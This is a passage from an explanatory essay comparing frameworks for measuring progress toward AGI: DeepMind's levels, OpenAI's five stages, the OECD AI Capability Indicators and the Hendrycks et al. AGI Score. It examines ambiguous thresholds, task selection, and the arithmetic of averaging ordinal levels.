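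Outsiders who use the DeepMind levels have reached similar conclusions. In 2026, before Astra's release, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that models were still worse than almost everyone at managing work that takes more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat them and learning from long experience. He noted that even a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper rated models no higher than Emerging.

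After Astra came out, however, the consultancy Forrester announced that "competent AGI" had arrived. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses the term for a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and notices gaps in its own knowledge. In DeepMind's terms, a system confined to one domain is narrow, so it could not be a Competent AGI however well it worked. Much of Forrester's disagreement with Genewein and colleagues is over how the level is defined, but readers who know only the level's name would think they disagree about the technology.

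### How freely a system acts

Morris and colleagues rate a system's autonomy, meaning how much freedom people give it, separately from its ability, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, people do everything without AI. At levels 1 to 3, AI is first a tool (a translation app that reads a sign), then a consultant that helps when asked (summarising a set of documents), then a collaborator (a chess program that trains a player). At level 4, "AI as an Expert", the system leads and a person gives guidance. At level 5, it is an agent that acts on its own.

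People may choose a low level of autonomy even for a very able system. For example, a driving examiner would want a learner to take the test in a car with no automation, however good self-driving cars became. More able systems give people more levels of autonomy to choose from. The researchers thought that an Emerging AGI would probably be able enough to act as a consultant, but that a fully autonomous agent would probably require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence.

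Companies now sell agents built on models that, in Genewein and colleagues' view, have not reached Competent AGI. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because a level 5 agent must also act as people would want without constant oversight and know when to consult them. But it does show why ability and autonomy need separate labels. "Expert" is especially confusing because it names a level on both scales.

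### The numbers behind "most"

The rule for a general rating looks like plain English, but an assessor can apply it only by treating it as a calculation:

(number of tasks with p ≥ t) / (number of all tasks) ≥ m

Here p is the system's percentile among skilled adults on a given task, t is the percentile the level requires, and m is the share of tasks that counts as "most". Morris and colleagues set t at 50, 90 and 99 for the three middle levels. They don't specify m or list the tasks, and they say little about who counts as skilled.

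Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. This is a simplified version of what Genewein and colleagues describe, a system that is superhuman in places but not general enough. Its level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most", which the definitions don't specify. If "most" means more than half, the system passes both Competent and Expert, because the 95th percentile is above the 90th that Expert requires. If "most" means 80%, it fails Competent and remains Emerging, two levels lower.

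Averaging gives another answer. The system's mean percentile is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65, which would make it Competent. But averaging percentiles has the same problem that Stevens pointed out for ranks, which is that the steps between them are unequal.

Morris and colleagues do not settle whether "most" means a majority or a much larger share. They write that a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have that level of generality. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and they do not commit to 90% or any other figure.

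The choice of m also determines what counts as progress. Under the 80% rule, improving the system's performance on its strong tasks from the 95th percentile to the 99th would not change its level. To move up, it would have to improve from the 20th percentile to the 50th on half of its weak tasks, as measured against skilled people on each one. Under the "more than half" rule, the same improvement on its strong tasks would raise it from Expert to Virtuoso.

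Even with m fixed, the result depends on how the testers divide work into tasks. A system that is strong on six of ten tasks scores 60% and fails the 80% rule. If the testers split each of those six tasks into three smaller ones, the system is strong on 18 of 22, or 82%, and passes.

Choosing the tasks is also partly a matter of values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts the DeepMind levels among accounts of AGI that begin with seemingly neutral goals, such as a common language for comparing models. It's hard to stay neutral while picking tasks that people value. A panel of nurses and a panel of software executives would produce different lists, and a system could reach the Competent level on only one of them.

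It's similarly unclear who counts as "skilled adults." Suppose 1,000 adults speak both French and English, and 100 of them are professional translators. A system that translates better than 700 of the amateurs and 20 of the professionals is at the 72nd percentile of the whole group, so it's Competent at translation. Among the professionals, it's at the 20th percentile. The fluency rule for English writing suggests using the whole group, but a publisher deciding whether to replace a translator needs to know how the system compares with professionals.

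Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. That compares it with people in general, but the Expert level requires reaching the 90th percentile of people with the relevant skill. They added that the system might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write good enough prompts. The rating therefore depends on whether the assessor judges the system by the best it can do or by what ordinary users get from it.

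The comparison also depends on which tools the human group has. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and much more capable still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans should have tools and suggested that the answer might depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would prefer to compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

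To rate a system at the upper levels, an assessor also needs a large sample of people. Among 100 skilled adults, only about one will be above the 99th percentile, so a Virtuoso rating could depend on whether a single gifted person took part.

Requiring a minimum in every area avoids arguments over "most". *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups abilities into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and gives a system a level only if it clears a threshold in every family. Within each family, only the system's worst result on any set of tests counts. A system that excelled at everything except memory would therefore get only the level its memory qualified for. The rule is clear but may be harsh. People who are poor at one kind of thinking can still be generally intelligent, which is one reason Morris and colleagues didn't expect to demand 100%.

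### The test that nobody supplied

Morris and colleagues admit that their placements of AI systems are approximate and that unambiguous ones would require a standard benchmark. They describe what this benchmark should be like but don't propose one. It should cover abilities from language and spatial reasoning to creativity and social intelligence, and check whether a system can learn new skills, tell when to ask for help and infer what people are thinking. Researchers would need to validate tests made for people before using them on machines. They would also have to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do.

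They also expect to include open-ended tasks that might require qualitative evaluation, so even the finished benchmark might rely on human judges for some results.

They stopped there because the job is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. That decision is sensible, at least for the tasks. DeepMind sells AI models, and competitors would have little reason to trust a test of AGI that it had written alone. Benchmarks have also saturated or leaked so quickly since 2023 that a scale tied to one of them would probably have needed rewriting by now.

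The missing value of m is harder to excuse. Morris and colleagues call it "an open research question", but research could only inform the choice, and a person would still have to make it. If a study found that systems which pass 85% of a broad benchmark rarely fail at ordinary office jobs, someone would have to decide how rare is rare enough. The researchers had already made similar choices when they set the performance thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles without experiments to determine them. A provisional 90% for breadth would have been no more arbitrary, and other people could have tested systems against it and argued for a better number.

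It was reasonable for DeepMind to leave the choice of tasks to others, but its definition was incomplete because it didn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". In March 2026, DeepMind proposed a testing procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It changed the comparison group to adults with at least an upper secondary education and looked at all ten cognitive faculties in its framework instead of "most" tasks.

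### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale has no percentiles at all. In July 2024 the company showed its employees five stages on the way to AGI, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the one-line definitions from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
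4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI believed that it was at stage 1 and approaching stage 2, as PYMNTS reported.

Each stage is named after a kind of system, which makes the scale easy to remember. A manager who has never heard of percentiles can picture a chatbot or an agent. But the definitions are short, so an assessor has to work out what would move a system up a stage.

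Press reports partly clarify the step from chatbot to reasoner. PYMNTS describes a reasoner as solving problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and ForkLog adds that it should do so without tools. The natural test would be to give the system and people with doctorates problems that are new to both. The assessor would still have to choose the subjects, since a system might match chemists but not historians.

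According to Quartz, a system would have to take actions for a user over "several days" to count as an agent. Records of finished assignments would be good evidence of this, especially if they showed how often someone had to step in. The reported wording gives no minimum success rate, so it is unclear whether one success in ten would be enough.

What counts as reaching the innovator step depends heavily on the wording. In the document that Bloomberg reproduced, the AI only has to be able to "aid in invention", while in PYMNTS's version it has to be able to develop innovations. A system that suggests a useful experiment to a chemist meets the weaker version. A system would presumably meet the stronger one by producing something new that specialists accept, with a clear account of what people contributed. Evidence for the last step would have to come from an organisation whose work the system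 had taken over, and it would matter a great deal whether that was a corner shop or a hospital.

The order of the stages is also open to question. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can aid in invention but can't hold a conversation, so it would qualify for stage 4 while failing stage 1. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improvements to production chip circuits among the things current AI can produce, so a system could meet the weaker wording of OpenAI's stage 4 and still be less than Competent on DeepMind's scale. A system's stage therefore doesn't show how broad it is, or even whether it can do what the earlier stages describe.

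It's also not obvious where AGI belongs on OpenAI's scale. Goldman (2024) raised the question in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, since OpenAI's mission is about AGI and the company has its own definition of it. An AI that does the work of a whole organisation seems to go beyond that definition, because no single person can do that much. A system could also outperform people at most paid jobs, one at a time, without being able to run a company.

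OpenAI drew up the stages, graded itself by them and kept the right to revise them. Quartz reported that executives could change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board, and the company called them a work in progress, according to 311 Institute. Revision is reasonable for a new scale, but anyone outside the company who relies on it needs a dated copy of the definitions, because the definition of stage 4 may have changed by the time OpenAI claims to have reached it.

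### Finer grades of generality

Another weakness of DeepMind's scale is that it has only two columns for breadth, so a program that plays only Go and a car that handles everything involved in driving are both "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know the degree to forecast a system's impact. A general-purpose agent may cause trouble across many sectors at once, which a specialised one is unlikely to do.

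In fairness, Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a matter of degree. The complaint applies to the table, where that range becomes a choice between two words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer five grades, above a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

- G.1: masters one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
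- G.3: works successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity
- G.4: works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks

They put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. These placements are now out of date, but they show what the extra grades add.

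AlphaGo would reach G.2 if it mastered other board games. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, although DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero belongs at G.2 if the "agent" is the learning method, but each trained copy is still at G.1 if the copies are graded separately. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the assessor has to decide what counts as the system before grading it. Waymo's car would have to do well at something quite unlike driving, such as drafting a contract, to move from G.2 to G.3.

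Moving a system from G.3 to G.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale requires a list of human cognitive domains and evidence that the system succeeds in more than half of them. "Majority" is clearer than "most", but they give neither the list nor a standard of success. They grade autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals and its power to affect its surroundings on separate scales, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three. The two systems get the same generality grade because it is based on the domains in which a system works and reflects little about how well it works in them.

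Like Morris and colleagues, they leave consistent measurement to later work. There was still no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics when Lassiter and Bent (2026) set out to build one in *Defining AI Agents*.

The system at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks would be hard to grade here too. DeepMind's levels need a number for breadth, whereas these grades need one for how well a system must perform to succeed in a domain. Suppose the system's strong tasks fill 60% of the domains and its weak ones fill the rest. If success means matching the median skilled adult, it succeeds in a majority of domains and gets G.4. If the 20th percentile is good enough, it succeeds in all of them and gets G.5.

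## How the OECD rates AI on worded scales

DeepMind and OpenAI published their levels without a full procedure for deciding which level a system had reached. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compares its members' economies and schools, has gone furthest in supplying one. Over five years, the OECD and more than 50 outside experts developed the AI Capability Indicators, which describe in words how AI compares with people in nine abilities. A trial version came out in June 2025.

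The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains why the organisation, which tests 15-year-olds around the world, wanted worded descriptions of AI. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, the harder of the two general-knowledge tests that Costa compared, but the team said nobody really knew whether this meant AI was ready for use throughout the economy. With the indicators, a minister doesn't need to interpret such figures, but the experts who assign the levels still use whatever test results they can find.

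### Nine abilities, five levels

Five of the nine scales cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. One combines critical thinking with metacognition, and another covers knowledge, learning and memory. The last two, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, are about robots. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the trial version. The OECD rates abilities instead of work tasks because the economy contains tens of thousands of tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities.

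Each ability has a five-level scale, ordered by difficulty for AI. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes level 1 as problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information the way Google Search does. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each step up is meant to reflect a different kind of capability, such as coping with an unfamiliar setting, not just better results on the same work.

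On the language scale, level 3 systems "reliably understand and generate semantic meaning using multi-corpus knowledge", according to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*. They also show advanced logical and social reasoning, handle text, speech and images, work in many languages and "adapt through iterative learning techniques". Critical thinking comes only at level 5. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively suggests, for example, that a teacher needs level 5 language to give clear instructions and adapt her feedback to pupils with different skills and cultural backgrounds.

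A minister would learn more from this description than from a score of 0.893. But "multi-corpus knowledge" is not plain English, and two experts could easily disagree about what counts as "advanced" reasoning.

### How experts choose a level

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales. Ideally, they would have used formal tests that both people and AI systems could take, but many abilities have no such tests. The experts therefore combined benchmark results with evidence from competitions and studies of individual systems, and used their own judgement to fill the gaps.

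The ratings also required judgement where tests existed. On the vision scale, a level 3 system copes with some variation in lighting and in the objects it must recognise, while a level 4 system copes with large variations. A benchmark can measure how often a system recognises a chair in dim light, but an expert must decide whether the photographs vary enough to count as evidence for level 4.

AI must also perform robustly and reliably to reach a level, so one impressive demonstration isn't enough. The OECD reports that the experts found a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities but kept vision at level 3 because those systems were not yet reliable.

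Twenty-five researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work in late 2024. Some considered whether the set of scales was comprehensive, and others examined the scales in their own fields. Their review could catch a badly written descriptor or a missing ability, but it couldn't show how reliable the ratings were, because that would require independent ratings of the same systems.

The OECD's chapter on its method gives no measure of agreement between raters. Readers see one level per ability and can't tell whether the experts were unanimous or nearly evenly split. This omission is surprising because the OECD had already asked experts to rate AI on a test of adult skills.

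### "All aspects" or "most aspects"

The OECD states its central rule in two ways. In the chapter on method, AI at a given level must be able to reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, but in the overview of the ratings, it needs only "most aspects" of what the level describes.

For language, the OECD's experts placed large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models could not reason analytically in a sound way, tended to make up false information (hallucination) and did not learn dynamically. The experts still chose level 3 because the models had most of its other features. If the rule had required all of a level's features, they would have had to choose level 2.

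Readers who see only the level 3 descriptor would think these models are capable of advanced logical reasoning, which is one of the abilities the experts thought they lacked. The short commentary on the rating corrects this, so it is more informative than either the number or the descriptor, but a minister who has been promised a simple scale may never read it.

The OECD's scale has the same problem as DeepMind's levels, which don't specify a share of tasks. The OECD could solve it by listing the aspects of each level and marking which ones AI has reached. Experts could still disagree about whether a model's reasoning was sound, but readers would at least know what they disagreed about.

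### What the experts found in 2024

The published ratings describe the best AI systems of November 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model and OpenAI had released only a preview of o1. The OECD gave these levels and reasons:

| Ability | Level | Leading systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models such as GPT-4o | unsound reasoning and hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; social robots such as Sony's AIBO | GPT-4o had limited social perception, and robots solved only basic problems |
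| Problem solving | 2 | symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules | language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | language models | trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models and similar systems | no gradual learning from interaction with the world |
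| Vision | 3 | specialised vision systems | trouble with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | robotic arms in controlled factories | trouble with cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots and industrial automation | no reliable multi-step work or collaboration with people |

No single AI system had all the abilities in the table. The 3 for creativity came from AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games but can't write text. Language models got only a 2. On problem solving, the OECD team put language models at level 1 and symbolic systems at level 2, for work such as logistics planning.

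The OECD openly combines the best systems in its ratings, which makes sense for describing the whole field but is less helpful to someone choosing a product. A hospital that bought a language model in 2024 because of these ratings would not have got AlphaZero's creativity or a planning system's skill at scheduling.

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, but this clustering is less informative about AI than it seems. The OECD acknowledges that it results from how the experts built the scales, with what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones. A rating of 3 on a five-level scale doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability.

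At least one reason for a rating now looks doubtful. The experts thought that language models could not produce work substantially different from existing human knowledge, because of their probabilistic design and their training on human writing. They based this prediction on how the models work, whereas DeepMind's first principle was to judge systems by what they can do. Astra has since solved two previously unsolved Erdős problems. The two proofs are a good reason to look again at what the models produce, though they don't establish broad creativity.

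### Scales that don't line up

A level 3 on one scale may represent more progress than a level 3 on another, as the treatment of hallucination shows. The OECD notes that its experts expected AI to overcome hallucination at level 5 on the knowledge scale. The related skill of critical thinking also appears at level 5 on the language scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The experts who wrote the scales evidently had different ideas of how hard the problem was, and the OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales.

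The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts, as the OECD admits. Matching an average person's drawing is much easier than matching a professional illustrator's, but the same level number could stand for either. The OECD plans to make these comparisons consistent unless there is a good reason for them to differ.

Many of the middle levels have standard benchmarks, but tests are scarcest at the upper levels, where the experts sometimes had to make estimates without solid measurements. As AI improves, the experts will therefore have to rely more on judgement, just as people start using the ratings for larger decisions. Social interaction and creativity have few formal tests at any level. The OECD hopes to identify the missing tests and eventually build them, creating what its team calls "a PISA for AI". The descriptions would then guide the choice of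 tests, and scores would supply more of the evidence.

The ratings have also become outdated quickly. The OECD planned to update them at the beginning of 2026 and regularly after that. It also planned to launch a panel of experts that year, with monthly surveys modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. In June 2026, the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured a new measure of how AI might affect jobs, but no updated ratings or panel.

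The OECD argues that human abilities are a stable standard for measuring AI because they change little over time. That may be true, but the standard is of limited use if the ratings aren't updated. A benchmark's owner can rerun the same tests when a new model comes out. The OECD will probably always be slower, because it has to gather evidence across nine abilities and get experts to interpret it. The monthly survey could help, particularly if the OECD publishes the spread of answers.

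### From levels to jobs

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) turns the worded levels back into numbers. It compares the abilities that occupations require with those that AI has, and summarises the difference in an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that AI's abilities are close to those the job requires.

The OECD had outlined the approach a year earlier. People who know an occupation would judge what level it requires on each scale. Researchers would start with a sample of jobs and tasks, then use AI and statistical methods to extend the judgements to the rest. They could then calculate the gap between each requirement and AI's current level on that scale.

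Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports results for about 900 occupations. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, followed by production at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal work and education are both at 5.8, and community and social service has the largest gap, at 6.4. Bookkeeping and auditing clerks are among the occupations with a gap at or near zero.

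The OECD presents these figures as potential exposure, and actual effects will depend on regulation, adoption and people's choices. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* adds costs and the structure of tasks. These are sensible cautions about using the index to predict job losses. Whether the levels can meaningfully be subtracted and added is a separate question.

### Arithmetic on levels

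The OECD's levels are ordinal, so their averages depend on how they are numbered. If one AI system is at level 3 on both language and problem solving, and another is at levels 1 and 4, the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the second would have the higher average, 4.5 against 4.

The steps between levels are equal under the ordinary labels but double in size each time under the new ones. The descriptors don't show which spacing is right. The doubling labels may even be more accurate if the upper levels are much harder to reach than the lower ones.

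Gaps between AI and jobs have the same weakness. A simple index, used here only as an illustration, would add up AI's shortfalls:

gap = Σ max(0, rᵢ − aᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the level the job requires on ability i, and aᵢ is AI's level. The formula leaves out any ability on which AI already exceeds the level the job requires.

Suppose two jobs are compared using the 2024 ratings. The first needs level 5 in language, where AI is at level 3, and is otherwise within AI's reach, so its gap is 2. The second needs level 3 in problem solving, social interaction and metacognition, where AI is at level 2 in each, so its total gap is 3. The first job seems more exposed because its gap is smaller. With the doubling labels, the first job's gap becomes 16 − 4 = 12 and the second's becomes 3 × (4 − 2) = 6, so the second job seems more exposed, although neither the jobs nor the AI has changed.

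Adding the shortfalls also treats a step in language as equal to a step in manipulation, which is hard to defend when the experts placed related improvements at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. And it counts several small shortfalls the same as one large one, although a single missing ability may stop AI from doing a job.

The OECD's 2025 outline of the method proposes calculating gaps but does not discuss whether the steps between levels are equal. Its description of the levels gives some reason to doubt that they are, since it says the levels differ in kind. A total may still be useful as a rough guide, much as Stevens conceded for averages of ranks. The large difference between office support at 0.8 and social service at 6.4 probably reflects a real difference in the work, but the difference between food service at 2.5 and sales at 2.6 is too small to support a conclusion.

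Some conclusions don't depend on which numbers label the levels. If AI meets or exceeds a job's required level on every ability, the gap is zero under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If one job requires at least as much as another on every ability, its gap in the simple index can't be smaller. The OECD could therefore report which jobs have no shortfall, and which abilities AI falls short on for the rest, without assuming how far apart the levels are.

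Even a gap of zero doesn't mean that an AI can do a firm's bookkeeping. The OECD warns that the indicators are too broad for evaluating particular applications. The ratings also combine different kinds of AI, so a job with no gap might need several systems working together. The small firm would still want to check whether the product it was considering could handle unsorted receipts.

According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by just one level, work in computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences would also become exposed to AI. A government planning retraining needs to know whether AI has already made that advance, but ratings from November 2024 are too old to show this.

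### Level 5 as a test of AGI

The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This avoids the problem with arithmetic, since an assessor only has to check whether AI has reached the top of each scale. It also avoids DeepMind's undefined "most" tasks, because outstanding language ability can't make up for poor social interaction. A government could also see which scales AI fell short on.

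The OECD would have to rate a single system on all nine scales before anyone could rely on the proposal. As things stand, nine systems could each reach level 5 on a different scale, and the published table would show a 5 in every row. AGI usually means one system that can combine its abilities, and the OECD notes that narrow abilities may be hard to bring together in a general system.

It would also have to choose between "all aspects" and "most aspects". If "most aspects" were enough, a system could reach level 5 on the knowledge scale without being able to learn from experience, as long as it had most of the other features. It could have one such weakness on each scale and still pass. Requiring "all aspects" would prevent this, but it might require more than any one person can do, especially on scales that compare AI with experts.

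The OECD criticises DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that outperforms everyone at every task, as abstract and hard to measure. The OECD's own level 5 has much the same problem for now, because someone must decide what all the aspects of human creativity are, and there are few tests to help.

The OECD describes AGI as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities, but two of its nine scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are about robots. A system confined to a computer could do every office job and still not qualify as AGI because it couldn't pick up a cup. The OECD could leave out both scales, as DeepMind left out physical tasks. It would then also need to revise the social interaction scale, because its experts counted GPT-4o's lack of a body among its limitations there.

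## Turning descriptions of intelligence into numbers

The OECD wrote its levels first and did arithmetic with them later, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) set out to produce a number from the start. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and turns that definition into an AGI Score, on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

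The 33 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Another co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the score's categories come from.

### A list borrowed from IQ tests

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory describes how human mental abilities are related. Its evidence comes mostly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. Suppose thousands of people take thirty short tests. If people who know many synonyms also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at mazes, the analyst treats each group of correlated results as a sign of an underlying ability.

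The theory arranges these abilities in three layers, according to the summary in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, and the middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. The top layer is general intelligence, which the theory includes because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

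Most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory. It also offers something that DeepMind's 2023 levels lacked, a list of what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
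| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
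| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A system earns the points by passing smaller tests within each domain. It gets one point for science if it achieves the top grade in physics, chemistry or biology on the American exams that school pupils take for college credit, and two points if it does so in at least two of these subjects. It earns all three points for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on essay questions from a graduate school entrance test. Other tasks are simpler, such as counting the letter t in "tennessee" or supplying the next word after hearing the opening of "White Christmas".

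Many of the pass marks are round numbers that somebody had to choose. For example, common sense is worth two points with no partial credit, and one of its requirements is a score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical problems. Both points can therefore depend on whether a system scores 84% or 86%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat most benchmark results as necessary but not sufficient. Testers may use the best tests available, and they should rephrase questions to catch memorised answers. Different testers can therefore give the same model different AGI Scores, and readers are expected to decide whether a tester's judgement was reasonable. Although the AGI Score is a percentage, it is closer to a sum of criterion-based judgements than to a capability score, because neither the tasks nor the marking is fixed.

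Adding up the scores still helps, because anyone who thinks 57% is wrong can point to a row of the table and say what its score should be. Readers couldn't do this with Mollick's "almost" because they couldn't tell how much each failure had counted.

### What 57% is a percentage of

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom co-authored the paper that scored GPT-5, call the model roughly halfway to AGI. But they expect ordinary engineering to recover most of the 43 points it was missing, and think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. If they are right, the 10 points for storage could take longer than the other 33 together, so the score can't measure how much work is left.

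A numerical score makes a forecast about AGI easier to check. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Two people could still score that model differently, but they would disagree about particular tests rather than about what "AGI" means.

The score also stops rising once a system reaches the standard of a well-educated adult in a domain. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, although GPT-5 Pro solved only 13% of the problems on FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra solved 97.6% of them but can't score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics. This is consistent with the definition, since few well-educated adults do research mathematics, but it means the AGI Score doesn't reflect some of the most striking progress of the past year.

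It's less clear that a well-educated adult would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, so a well-educated lawyer who has forgotten her calculus would lose points. DeepMind's researchers object in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing tests of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, we can read 57% as a share of the listed tasks, but we don't know what share an actual adult would manage.

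The score is also not yet a record of progress. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the results still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have replaced both, so the zeros and gaps in the table don't show how Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would score.

### Equal weights and human categories

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every domain at 10% to reward breadth. This makes speed count as much as reasoning, which is questionable. Long-term memory gets 20% only because they split it into two domains. If it were one of nine equal domains, GPT-5 would score 61%. If memory storage alone were worth 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 44%.

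They acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many reasonable schemes and that the total "could be misleading", so they recommend publishing the whole profile with it. The comparison between the models depends less on the weights than either total does. GPT-4 would score 28% under the nine-domain scheme and 21% under the one that favours memory, and GPT-5 scores about twice as high under both. The weights therefore matter little for judging whether models improved between 2023 and 2025, but they can determine whether a model passes 50%.

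The domains also overlap, so one weakness can lower the score in several places. Khoja and Hiscott note that models do poorly on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, but top models score 15 to 40 points better when given the same puzzles as text. Much of what looks like weak reasoning may therefore be poor vision. GPT-5 lost six points under visual processing, three more on the visual part of working memory and two on finding patterns, and better vision might recover many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities depend on each other and regard the overlap as a fact about intelligence. That is reasonable for people, but it makes the equal weights harder to interpret, since vision counts for more than its official 10%.

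A deeper objection is that the categories come from differences between people. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short vocabulary test because people's vocabulary correlates with many of their other abilities. These correlations may not hold in machines. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful categories for machines, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" are not very insightful. They also point out that when researchers ran factor analysis on language models, the factors changed within months as researchers added new models to the sample.

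Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. People are the only example of general intelligence we have, so if AGI means matching a person, human abilities are the natural checklist. The researchers also test many narrow abilities directly, so they rely less on one ability standing in for another. Using CHC theory as a checklist is reasonable, but the century of evidence behind it is about how abilities cluster in people, so it can't show that a machine's intelligence is made up of ten equal parts.

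Models can sometimes work around a weak or missing ability. One that can't store new memories may keep a very long conversation in its context, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want them mistaken for the missing ability, so their testers turn off web search for common sense, although they allow it for current affairs. They also argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't be enough for work that lasts weeks. But a customer may not care whether an assistant remembered her instructions or looked them up, as long as it follows them. The scoring favours the underlying ability, and the total doesn't show that this choice is open to dispute.

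### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up the domains lets a strength in one offset a weakness in another. Compare a system that gets 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth with one that gets 81 in all ten. Both have an average of 81. Two other ways of combining the results separate them. The minimum is simply the lowest result. The geometric mean multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root:

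geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

One zero makes the whole product zero.

| Results | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 90, one at 30 | 84 | 81 | 30 |

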